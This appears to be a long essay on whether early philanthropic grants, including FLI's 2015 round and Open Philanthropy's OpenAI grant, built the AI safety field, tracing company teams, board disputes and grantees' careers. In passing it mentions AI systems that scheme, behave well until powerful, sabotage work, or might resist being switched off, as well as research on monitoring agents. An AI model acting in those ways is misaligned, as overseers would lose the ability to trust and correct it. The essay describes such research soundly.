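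In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same general approach of learning from human feedback, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano thinks a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that somebody would eventually have taken up the technique anyway. His critics reply that hardly any other company had set it up between GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, and that Anthropic, which had, employed many former OpenAI staff. Both sides can accept that others would have adopted the technique at some point, but the overlap in staff makes it very hard to say how soon.

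Companies did hire after that. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reported that research and engineering hiring across the industry had grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022, and that OpenAI's headcount in those roles was growing by about 97 per cent a year. Those figures cover all research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Still, a safety team at OpenAI would have to nearly double every year to keep its share of the staff, and a company growing that fast can afford to do that.

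The dates count against the claim that the field would have formed at the same time without the seed funding. FLI named its grantees in 2015, but commercial pressure to make language models obedient and inoffensive began around 2020 and became intense after ChatGPT. If companies had hired safety researchers only when their products needed them, the field would have started roughly five years later than it did, when nearly all the early grants had ended.

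### Company safety teams in 2026

DeepMind employed safety researchers well before it sold chatbots. Shane Legg, who co-founded the London company in 2010, was describing advanced AI as his top risk for the century by 2011. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Legg later co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences.

Its safety work later ran through two teams, which *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* describes. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting capable systems to do what people want when people themselves find that hard to judge. According to *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the present AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of these two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

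*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team's work in detail. The team studies whether people can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also builds systems to monitor AI agents that Google uses internally, and tests that tempt a model to sabotage its work. Another group looks inside Google's Gemini models to learn how they reach their answers, and has helped build misuse detectors that now run in the live product. Google's wider policy for severe risks began largely in the team and now involves many others across the company.

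Reliable headcounts are scarce. In August 2024 the Google DeepMind team put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on the boundary used, excluding people working on present-day safety. It had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, faster than the industry-wide hiring that Fortune reported. An outside count in 2025 estimated about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. On those figures the three companies employed only about one in seven of the world's technical safety researchers, which would be surprising if company hiring had created the field.

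That count is rough. Its compiler worked from public websites and partly guessed how many people at each organisation worked on safety. One researcher objected that it missed many people whose organisations do not call themselves AI safety groups. The same problem arises inside companies, where an engineer who trains Gemini to refuse dangerous requests may or may not count as working on safety. Including everyone like that would make the company share much larger, but the field would then consist largely of product work.

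### What customers do not pay for

The second step of the argument holds for faults that users notice. It is much weaker for dangers that may come only from future systems, because customers cannot return a product over a fault it has not yet shown. An example is an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

Google DeepMind's account supports this. Shah and Farquhar write that for years their team "avoided working on things that were current-day priorities for Gemini", because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They changed course only recently, when they thought current models had become similar enough to dangerous future models for the work to carry over. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) add that their team focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. They find it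 plausible that much of the team's work would not have been done by anyone else. They also have the impression that most other technical safety researchers, especially those at AI companies, do not build the technical tools that governance will need, such as measures that work across companies. Farquhar and Shah have an obvious reason to call their team special in a recruiting post, but they also admit that its focus on future systems probably made it late to some useful work on present ones.

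Google still paid for this research, so a company's motives must extend beyond sales. Farquhar and Shah say that Google wants to be responsible and to influence industry-wide rules and norms. Concerns about reputation and regulation give a large company reasons to employ people who think about distant risks, and these reasons would have existed without FLI or Open Philanthropy. But they would have been weaker in 2016, when few politicians or customers had heard of the subject.

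Another version of the argument is that universities, rather than companies, would have built the field anyway. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, another forum post, points to the amount of relevant work by academics outside the AI safety community. One reply was that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that research aimed at something else would help little with the core problems. Whether the field would have arisen anyway therefore depends on how broadly one defines it. Research on robustness, safe exploration and learning from feedback was under way before 2015 and would have continued, but research on whether an AI system might deceive its overseers had no comparable academic base.

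### People who were already worried

The third step is that company hiring was a separate cause and would have happened without the grants. But the people who set up the company teams often came from the same circle as the funders and grantees. Christiano had an FLI grant before he went to OpenAI in 2017, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He was also a research associate at FHI. Amodei had reviewed FLI's proposals. Anca Dragan, one of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grantees, was helping to lead Google DeepMind's safety team by 2025.

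The overlap extends to the companies' founding. Musk and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, and Musk helped found OpenAI. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* claims that ideas about AI alignment, and the communities that discussed them, "played a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, concern about AI safety helped cause the hiring that supposedly would have produced the field anyway.

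Defenders of the "anyway" argument can reasonably reply that these people were interested in AI safety before anyone gave them a grant. Legg was worried years before FLI existed. Tallinn invested in DeepMind before he helped found FLI. Christiano began publishing his ideas on controlling AI no later than 2015, the year of the first awards. Several of them could have found jobs at AI companies without money from FLI or Open Philanthropy.

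The reply still supports the conclusion, but for a different reason. A small group of people who were already worried could have caused both the grants and the first company teams. Without the grants, that group would still have existed, and Christiano might still have gone to OpenAI to work on human preferences. Companies would then have had safety research early, mostly because of who worked there and hardly because of customer demand.

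However, a field with only a handful of people is fragile, and company teams need recruits. Google DeepMind's team looks for people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and it asks applicants whose jobs have not dealt with extreme risks to explain why they want to switch. Teams like that hire people who have already thought about the subject. The grants may have increased the number of such people by paying for students, but how much depends on what those students went on to do.

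It is also difficult to build a field that has to share its results inside companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned to commercial products, both restricted what their staff could publish and post online. The commercial pressure that created safety jobs also made it harder for safety staff to build on one another's work. But companies have also started to train outsiders. Google DeepMind's safety team advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in the two years to July 2026, and many of the people it has advised now work on safety full time at Anthropic, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind itself.

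## The case that the money achieved little or did harm

Not everyone agrees that grants or companies built a useful field. Some people suspect that many grantees took the money and carried on as before. Others accept that a field exists but think a few funders made it narrow. Critics of the OpenAI grant make a more serious charge, that it helped speed up the technology that worries safety researchers.

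### Old work under a new name

Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, raised the worry about relabelling in its April 2017 review of FLI's round. It contrasted relabelled projects with real attempts to find or solve open problems in controlling AI systems and making them reliable, but it gave no examples of relabelled projects and did not say how many there were.

Open Philanthropy's sorting of the 37 projects gives a rough idea of the scale. Daniel Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round. It probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, and at least some of those might have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good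 with limited resources. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. Two grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme it ran. If these groups do not overlap, they cover 29 projects and leave eight that Open Philanthropy did not describe.

The funder had strong reasons to look for good news, and it saw clear promise in 13 projects, about a third of the total. It had low confidence in this assessment because it had not studied the projects in depth. A third is a respectable result for a first attempt at funding an unfamiliar subject, and it is the best reply to the claim that the round achieved nothing.

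Much of the remaining money may have achieved little even though the grantees did not relabel other work as AI safety research. The eight grantees in effective altruism were already interested in AI safety and might not have needed the grants. If so, the grants did not make the field larger.

Open Philanthropy also looked at what its own top-up had funded. About eight projects had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is some evidence that the extra money didn't go to weak projects, but researchers might have done even the successful ones without it.

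Part of the dispute is about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It finds the view appealing but at odds with some of the ways AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. On the simple view, a professor who has spent ten years making self-driving cars more reliable was already an AI safety researcher and can honestly call the work "safety" in a grant application. But a grant that only continues this work buys the funder nothing new, so the label can be accurate even if the grant made no difference.

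The incentive to relabel research for funding lasted beyond the early grants. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why university language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke doesn't prove that anyone relabelled their work, and a professor who retitles a project for money may end up supervising students who care about the new subject.

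The criticism that grantees relabelled their existing work as safety research is the only one in this section that could show that no field was built. It could show this only if nearly all the grantees had carried on as before, and the share in Open Philanthropy's figures is much lower.

### A small circle

The complaint about insularity only makes sense if a field exists. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety form a community and decide what they know. They analysed web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and worry about human extinction, had merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

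Ahmed and colleagues describe recruitment and research as sustaining each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career at an AI company to reduce the risks, and reads the community's papers in the evening. Because such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach well beyond the community. A community with its own forums, careers, papers and prizes has most of what makes a field, so if anything the paper is evidence that somebody built one.

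The article by Ahmed and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the early grants. They trace the community to the early 2000s, and the money they single out for bringing its ideas into the mainstream came in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. They also aimed to describe a culture, not to measure how much funders changed it. Their article appeared in a special issue with a strong thesis of its own. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix quotes the issue's argument that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish.

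Transformer reports that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and that a tight-knit group of donors close to effective altruism pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. Friends, colleagues and partners often work for one another's funders or grantees. Christiano, for example, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

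Such a group may mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts by scientists fifty years ago to teach language to apes. Those scientists badly wanted to see language and over-interpreted what the animals did. The paper warns that safety researchers who expect rogue behaviour could make the same mistake.

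Some of the criticism comes from inside effective altruism. One critic, who had built up an AI policy group in the United States, reviewed the career histories of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The critic argued that these funders rely on informal judgement where other foundations publish scoring criteria, and that AI policy gives them little feedback to learn from. The critic had a stake in the matter, having sought money from such donors and complained of never learning what they expected. The staff reviewed were also employed many years after the early grants.

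Among the 2015–2017 grants, these complaints fit FLI's poorly and Open Philanthropy's better. Reviewers chose FLI's grantees from an open call that drew mostly academics. By Open Philanthropy's classification, about ten of FLI's 37 grants went to people or groups in or near effective altruism. That is a lot for such a small movement, and Bostrom's award was the largest in the round, but most grantees came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's staff chose its own grants without an open competition and knew many of the recipients.

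Some people at the time had the opposite complaint. Replying to a critic of the OpenAI grant in 2017, the blogger Aceso Under Glass wrote that it was painful for people who had worried about AI early to watch money go to "more socially acceptable people who dismissed the problem three years ago", but added that the latecomers might well be more effective.

A few donors pay for much of the field's work, which leaves it exposed if they change their minds. Defenders of the present arrangement say that a close community is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in current AI research. That is a reasonable defence of posting results online, but it doesn't explain why the field should depend on so few donors.

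### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a seat on the board. Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with another director and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

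Open Philanthropy wanted a partner in industry in case companies became more important to AI research than universities, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. If transformative AI arrived within twenty years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than any organisation that only studied risk. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect.

Open Philanthropy also recorded a disagreement with OpenAI, which had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought wide distribution might increase the danger, for example if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 it believed that OpenAI had moved closer to its own view.

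Open Philanthropy disclosed serious conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", so it relied partly on OpenAI employees when it judged OpenAI's importance, though it also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Disclosure lets outsiders give its judgement less weight, but they cannot know what a funder without such close ties would have decided.

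### Did the grant speed up AI?

Benjamin Hoffman objected to the deal within weeks. Its admirers had called the board seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that backers had pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that this was the problem, because if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else, most likely a public endorsement from the main funder of AI safety. In the comments, he argued that the grant either made OpenAI substantially bigger, which was bad if OpenAI's mission increased the risk, or mainly improved its reputation.

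His critics replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little need for anyone else's reputation. One participant in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had offered the seat as an invitation, with "no worries if not", rather than selling it.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI looks larger now than it did in 2017. A commenter on Hoffman's post pointed out that a pledge of $1 billion is different from having it in the bank, and later figures support this. Musk, OpenAI's best-known backer, put in $38 million over its early years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his 2026 lawsuit. OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2017 was $7.9 million, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of around $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million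 a year was equal to nearly a third of that.

One participant in the forum discussion, who had reviewed the 2016 correspondence and talked it over with Karnofsky, put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". They thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Other donors might also have given more. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI announced several new donors, including FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and a larger contribution from Reid Hoffman. If the forum participant is right, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, which many of OpenAI's critics would count in the grant's favour.

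Another participant disagreed, comparing OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being a breakthrough. With $30 million, OpenAI can make 30 draws, which gives it a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99^30). The effect depends heavily on how much other money it has. If it could already afford 200 draws, its chance was already 87 per cent, and 30 more add only three or four percentage points. The first participant, who had sat on the board of another AI research company, thought this model was entirely wrong. He or she said investors there had put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, so the company's survival did not depend on any single breakthrough.

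The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, as Hoffman feared. One defender of the grant, who thought it quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, still guessed that people from effective altruism working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. They thought the effect of the money was tiny by comparison, and doubted that most of those people were at OpenAI because of the grant. But if even a few were, the grant could have sped up AI more than $30 million of computing would have.

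People who agree about the facts still disagree about how much faster AI progress is acceptable in return for more focus on safety. The same defender thought it "an amazingly good trade" if the grant made AI progress 0.001 per cent faster and OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment, but expected the real speed-up to be much larger. A critic's instinct was that a speed-up of 0.1 per cent would do more harm than the extra focus did good, and neither had a way to measure the speed-up or the change in focus.

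Karnofsky defended the grant in an early 2023 podcast interview, which Patel published as *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad in itself because it leaves less time to prepare. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI had been a negative force, called the question "highly debatable", and thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also separated the grant from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. A circulated transcript garbles his final verdict, quoting him as saying that he does not look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ...".

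Elsewhere in the interview he says his job is to find ten things to try and let nine fail embarrassingly in the hope that one succeeds spectacularly. That is a good answer to the objection that a grant achieved nothing, but a weaker one to the charge of acceleration, because nine failures are acceptable only if all they do is waste money.

### What became of the board seat

Open Philanthropy had said it would judge the partnership partly by whether it led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The forum participant who had debriefed Karnofsky credited him with "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. The participant named no decision that had changed as a result, but said that legal reasons might limit what anyone could share and that influence on a board is hard to prove.

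Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. The relationship that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 thus eventually led to its own executive leaving the board. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, the seat later went to Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy research analyst.

In November 2023 the board, with Toner on it, fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) notes that people also attributed the firing to worries about AI safety. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. Earlier that year, OpenAI had announced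 that it would put a fifth of its computing into alignment, which one supporter of the 2017 grant took as a sign that the grant had worked. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that alignment work in 2024.

Defenders reply that it is unfair to judge a gamble only by its outcome. Traders on prediction markets thought for a while that Altman might stay gone, and if he had, few people would now call Open Philanthropy's influence a disappointment. This is a fair defense of the 2017 decision, but those who make it concede that the influence was more or less gone by the end of 2023.

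Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn evidence about how well the board had worked, but the case did not examine the grant. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that the judge told the lawyers the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported evidence from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review.

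Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers called Campbell as a witness.

McCauley's testimony weakens the case for the grant in one respect. She described a chief executive who controlled what directors learned, which would make a board seat worth much less. But most of her evidence concerned the period around Altman's removal, after Karnofsky had left, so it cannot show what he achieved on the board from 2017 until his departure. It also cannot show whether the grant sped up OpenAI's work. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, which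 is more than 400 times the size of the grant. With so much later money involved, nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's speed came from its early donors.

Critics who object that the funding sped up AI development can accept that it built a field. They can even argue that the field's success is part of the problem, since the alignment researchers at OpenAI developed the training method that made its chatbots pleasant to use.

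### Who has judged the money

The closest assessments of what the grants produced usually came from the funders themselves. Outsiders have mostly judged OpenAI, the wider community or AI progress in general.

| Who | When | Stake | What they credit to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | July 2015 | Ran MIRI, which had applied to FLI's round | Little so far; he stressed Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference |
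| Open Philanthropy, on FLI's round | April 2017 | Part-funder; Dewey had helped to run the round | 13 promising projects, a useful workshop and more legitimacy, with a small effect from its own share |
| Hoffman | April 2017 | Wrote as a private blogger | A harmful endorsement of OpenAI |
| Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah | Reported in 2020 | Shah was a student at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had funded | Nothing directly; they expected others to work on safety as problems appeared, though Gleave valued early foundations |
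| Karnofsky, interviewed by Patel | Early 2023 | Had led the funder and sat on OpenAI's board; married to an Anthropic founder | A part in OpenAI's early decisions |
| Marginal Revolution | 2023 | Economics blog outside the field | Nothing that one can separate from AI progress |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2024 | Academic critics of the community | Wider influence for its ideas, partly through FTX's money in 2022 |
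| Alexander Berger | 2025 | Ran Open Philanthropy | Field-building that looked "very prescient in hindsight" |
| Transformer | 2025 | Coefficient Giving is its main funder | Training programmes and fast-moving non-profits, within too small a circle |

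## What became of the grantees and their students

Careers are a useful check on the funders' own verdicts because the jobs people hold in 2026 do not depend on what Open Philanthropy hoped in 2017. But the grants may have had very little influence on someone who worried about AI before 2015 and works on it now. Starting from the famous grantees would also make success look more common than it was, so it is safer to begin with all 37 people who led FLI's projects.

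### The 37 project leaders

The round funded 32 research projects, a strategy centre, and four conference or education schemes. The work varied widely, according to the summaries that the Future of Life Institute published with the awards. André Platzer wanted to extend KeYmaera, his software for proving that machines such as aircraft collision-avoidance systems behave safely. Michael Wellman planned to study how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets, and Michael Webb looked for the best tax policy for the transition to a fully automated economy. Only 13 of the 37 summaries discuss AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.

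Later papers, interviews and profiles place seven of the 37:

| Leader | Later work | Place of AI safety in it |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI, founded a research non-profit, advises the US government | Main work |
| Long Ouyang | Trained language models from human feedback at OpenAI | Main work, at least until 2022 |
| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley, where he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI | A large part |
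| Thomas Dietterich | Learning systems that model their own competence | Part |
| Percy Liang | Machine learning at Stanford, including a test of AI systems' hacking ability | Part |
| Bart Selman | Reasoning, planning and computational sustainability at Cornell | Little, apart from a link to the Berkeley centre |
| Michael Wellman | Market mechanisms and game theory at Michigan | Little, apart from a link to the Berkeley centre |

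In total, safety became the main work for two people and is part of the work for three, while two mostly do other research and 30 are untraced. Russell is the hardest to classify. His profile in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* covers topics from planning to computer vision and lists the long-term future of AI among his current concerns. Wellman's profile there seems to date from about 2017.

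At least five of the 37, or 14 per cent, kept working on safety in some form. The true number is almost certainly higher, because the untraced group includes Nick Bostrom, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who were all committed to the subject when they applied. But the seven people traced are a poor basis for estimating how much higher, because people who stayed near AI safety are easier to find. Even Selman and Wellman could be traced through the Berkeley centre's list of faculty.

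### People who were already convinced

Christiano has probably influenced AI safety more than any other project leader. His 2015 proposal concerned an AI system that does what a human operator would have done if the operator had been involved. He recognized that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that some decisions might be too complicated for the operator to judge without help. He kept working on the second problem for years.

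He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Later he joined the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has worked on evaluating the most advanced models, including for abilities that matter to national security. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer there. In his government role he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

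Nine years after Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, a grantee from the much smaller FLI round has a formal say over the company's safety work. He was already publishing on AI safety by the year of the award and knew the people who cared about it, so his interest did not come from FLI. The grant gave him time, most visibly for his share of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That could still be valuable, since someone interested in the subject but without a salary usually has to work on something else.

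Katja Grace's award was much smaller and easier to account for. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute for her project on forecasting AI. Together, the grants were expected to cover a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. FLI's share paid for about a year of part-time work on an existing project whose question was already set. AI Impacts had already made a first estimate of how the brain's computing performance compares with a supercomputer's, and it was collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress.

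Evans, at Oxford, wanted AI systems to learn what people value by watching their choices. The usual methods assume that people choose perfectly, so if someone procrastinates on a task, these methods treat it as unimportant to them. Evans tried to include people's biases and ignorance in the model, so that the system could separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. His FLI project produced papers and an interactive online textbook, written partly for machine learning researchers outside the safety community. A textbook may do more than papers to bring in new people, but a count of papers leaves it out.

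Steinhardt, who ran the ICML workshop on reliable machine learning, was also one of the 37. FLI recommended $88,050 for a summer programme he led for exceptionally gifted high school students. His proposal listed AI safety research as "a primary consideration" in the classes on choosing a career, so he took the subject seriously before the grant. Those students would be in their late twenties now, and their careers would be a fairer test of the grant than his own.

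Dietterich was also interested in safety before the grant, and had discussed how to improve safety research in 2014. He was president of AAAI during the grant period, and the Future of Life Institute lists a dozen talks he gave between September 2015 and June 2016. He devoted his presidential address to making AI robust, then gave versions of it in Shenzhen and Nanjing. He also spoke at a White House workshop on safe AI. Russell gave 19 talks or panel appearances in eight months, including at CERN, Davos and the US National Intelligence Council. Neither man needed a research grant to get these invitations, but established professors who spend their time this way can change what their colleagues regard as a normal topic.

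A grantee who wrote up the ICML workshop thought "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions" and called the work excellent. The organisers included four of FLI's project leaders: Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and Adrian Weller. At least some of the 37 grantees were therefore working together within a year.

### Long Ouyang

Long Ouyang received one of the 37 grants. *AI Researcher Long Ouyang* (Kumar, 2016) lists the award as $99,750, the project title as "Democratizing Programming", and his position as thesis research. Stanford CoCoLab, which builds computational models of human thought and language, lists him as a former graduate student and postdoc.

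Ouyang studied program synthesis, in which a person supplies a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. Computers interpret requests too literally. A synthesiser asked for a word that starts with the letter *a* might return just "a", which satisfies the request but isn't useful. Davey (2017) wrote in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, introducing an interview with Ouyang, that what is literally true "isn't always what humans want". People do better because they consider why the speaker chose those particular words or examples. Ouyang planned to give the computer a model of how users pick their examples, so that it could infer what they meant.

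A sceptic in 2016 could have said that Ouyang's project relabelled other research as AI safety. FLI's call for proposals listed "validity" as a topic, meaning that a system which meets its formal requirements should not also do things nobody wanted. Ouyang's summary opens by calling "valid behavior" a goal of AI, but the rest reads like a thesis in cognitive science and programming and does not mention advanced AI. FLI's list of grantees' early publications does not name him, so anyone judging the project by its first-year papers would have considered it a disappointment.

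The publication index *Long Ouyang* shows that in 2018 Ouyang was still writing about how to infer text patterns from examples that people supply. From 2020 the titles are about human feedback, applied to summarising text, summarising whole books, and answering questions with a web browser. In 2022 he was first author of the paper on InstructGPT, the model OpenAI trained to do what its customers asked.

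The two problems are very similar. In both, a machine produces something that technically fits the request but isn't what the person wanted. The methods are very different, since Ouyang's thesis work used explicit probabilistic models of the user and InstructGPT learned from thousands of human judgements. The similarity of the problems and the order of events are the only evidence that FLI paid for the first half of one research programme and OpenAI for the second. Ouyang might have finished the same thesis with other funding and taken the same job.

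InstructGPT complicates the argument that companies would have built the field anyway. It is the best example of commercial demand for a safety technique, and OpenAI supplied the product, the computing and the reason to hurry. But two of FLI's 37 project leaders, Ouyang and Christiano, co-wrote the paper, and FLI had funded them roughly four to seven years earlier to work on closely related questions. This does not establish whether the grants increased the number of people doing such work.

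### Work that carried on, and work that faded

Other project leaders used the money to continue the work they were known for. Platzer's proposal said he would advance his existing verification tool, and the grant contributed to a new version, KeYmaera X. Stefano Ermon's project produced papers on sampling and on counting the solutions to logical problems, which are useful for providing guarantees about an AI system's probabilistic reasoning. FLI's call invited work on near-term problems if the solutions might be "important first steps" towards safety in more advanced systems, and its reviewers could see what they were funding.

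Whether such projects added to the field depends on how broadly one defines it. Proving that an aircraft system avoids collisions is safety research in the ordinary sense, but it leads hardly anyone to work on controlling AI that can outthink its designers. Some of Russell's work was similar. Alongside the papers on human values, FLI's list includes one he wrote with a colleague on a standard planning method.

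Bas Steunebrink's project at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA had the opposite profile. It aimed directly at self-improving machines with human-level intelligence or more. Many researchers hoped to prove mathematically that such a machine would stay safe after rewriting itself. Steunebrink thought proofs needed unrealistic assumptions about the world. He proposed "experience-based AI", or EXPAI, which would work like this:

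1. The machine makes a very small change to itself, adding something without erasing what was there.
2. It tries the change out and compares the results with experience.
3. It gradually relies more on changes that work and drops those that fail.
4. Its developers put it under pressure as it grows, to check that it keeps to the constraints they imposed.

Steunebrink promised a widely applicable method for controlling how such machines develop. By late 2016, FLI's list included three papers by him and his collaborators, all from the same conference on artificial general intelligence, and a 2013 technical report by the group, which came out two years before FLI awarded any money. (The list has 43 entries, several of them working papers, and FLI reported the same number of "peer-reviewed papers" to Open Philanthropy.) When FLI announced the award, people discussing it online searched for the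 term EXPAI and found nothing.

Steunebrink attended safety workshops in California and presented at several conferences, but his approach lost out. The main reason was that the systems that came to worry people were large neural networks, which are trained on enormous amounts of data and do not grow by small, reversible edits to themselves. A funder in 2015 could not easily have known that. Steunebrink's proposal addressed superintelligence directly but had much less effect than Ouyang's, which looked remote from superintelligence and led to a central method for training language models.

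### The Berkeley students

Russell links the two funders. In spring 2016, while he held his FLI grant, he taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" with Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. FLI lists the course among the round's results. That August, Open Philanthropy's $5.6 million launched a centre with almost the same name, and all three teachers appear among its faculty. FLI's money therefore supported at least part of a trial run for the centre. Russell was prominent enough to have attracted a large donor without the FLI grant, but by August he had a course, a research plan and a student's results to show.

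The student was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had started his doctorate in 2013. According to the centre, his research "has taken a turn to focus more on AI safety" at Berkeley. In his FLI proposal, Russell had promised a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system observes what somebody does to work out what they want. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers delivered it in 2016. In their version, the person and the robot play a game together in which the person knows the goal and can teach it, which should be much quicker than leaving the robot to watch and guess.

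The following year they analysed when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, but does not know *U*. If it acts without waiting, the expected value is E[*U*], the average over the values it thinks possible. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits and the person allows the action only when *U* is positive, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either.

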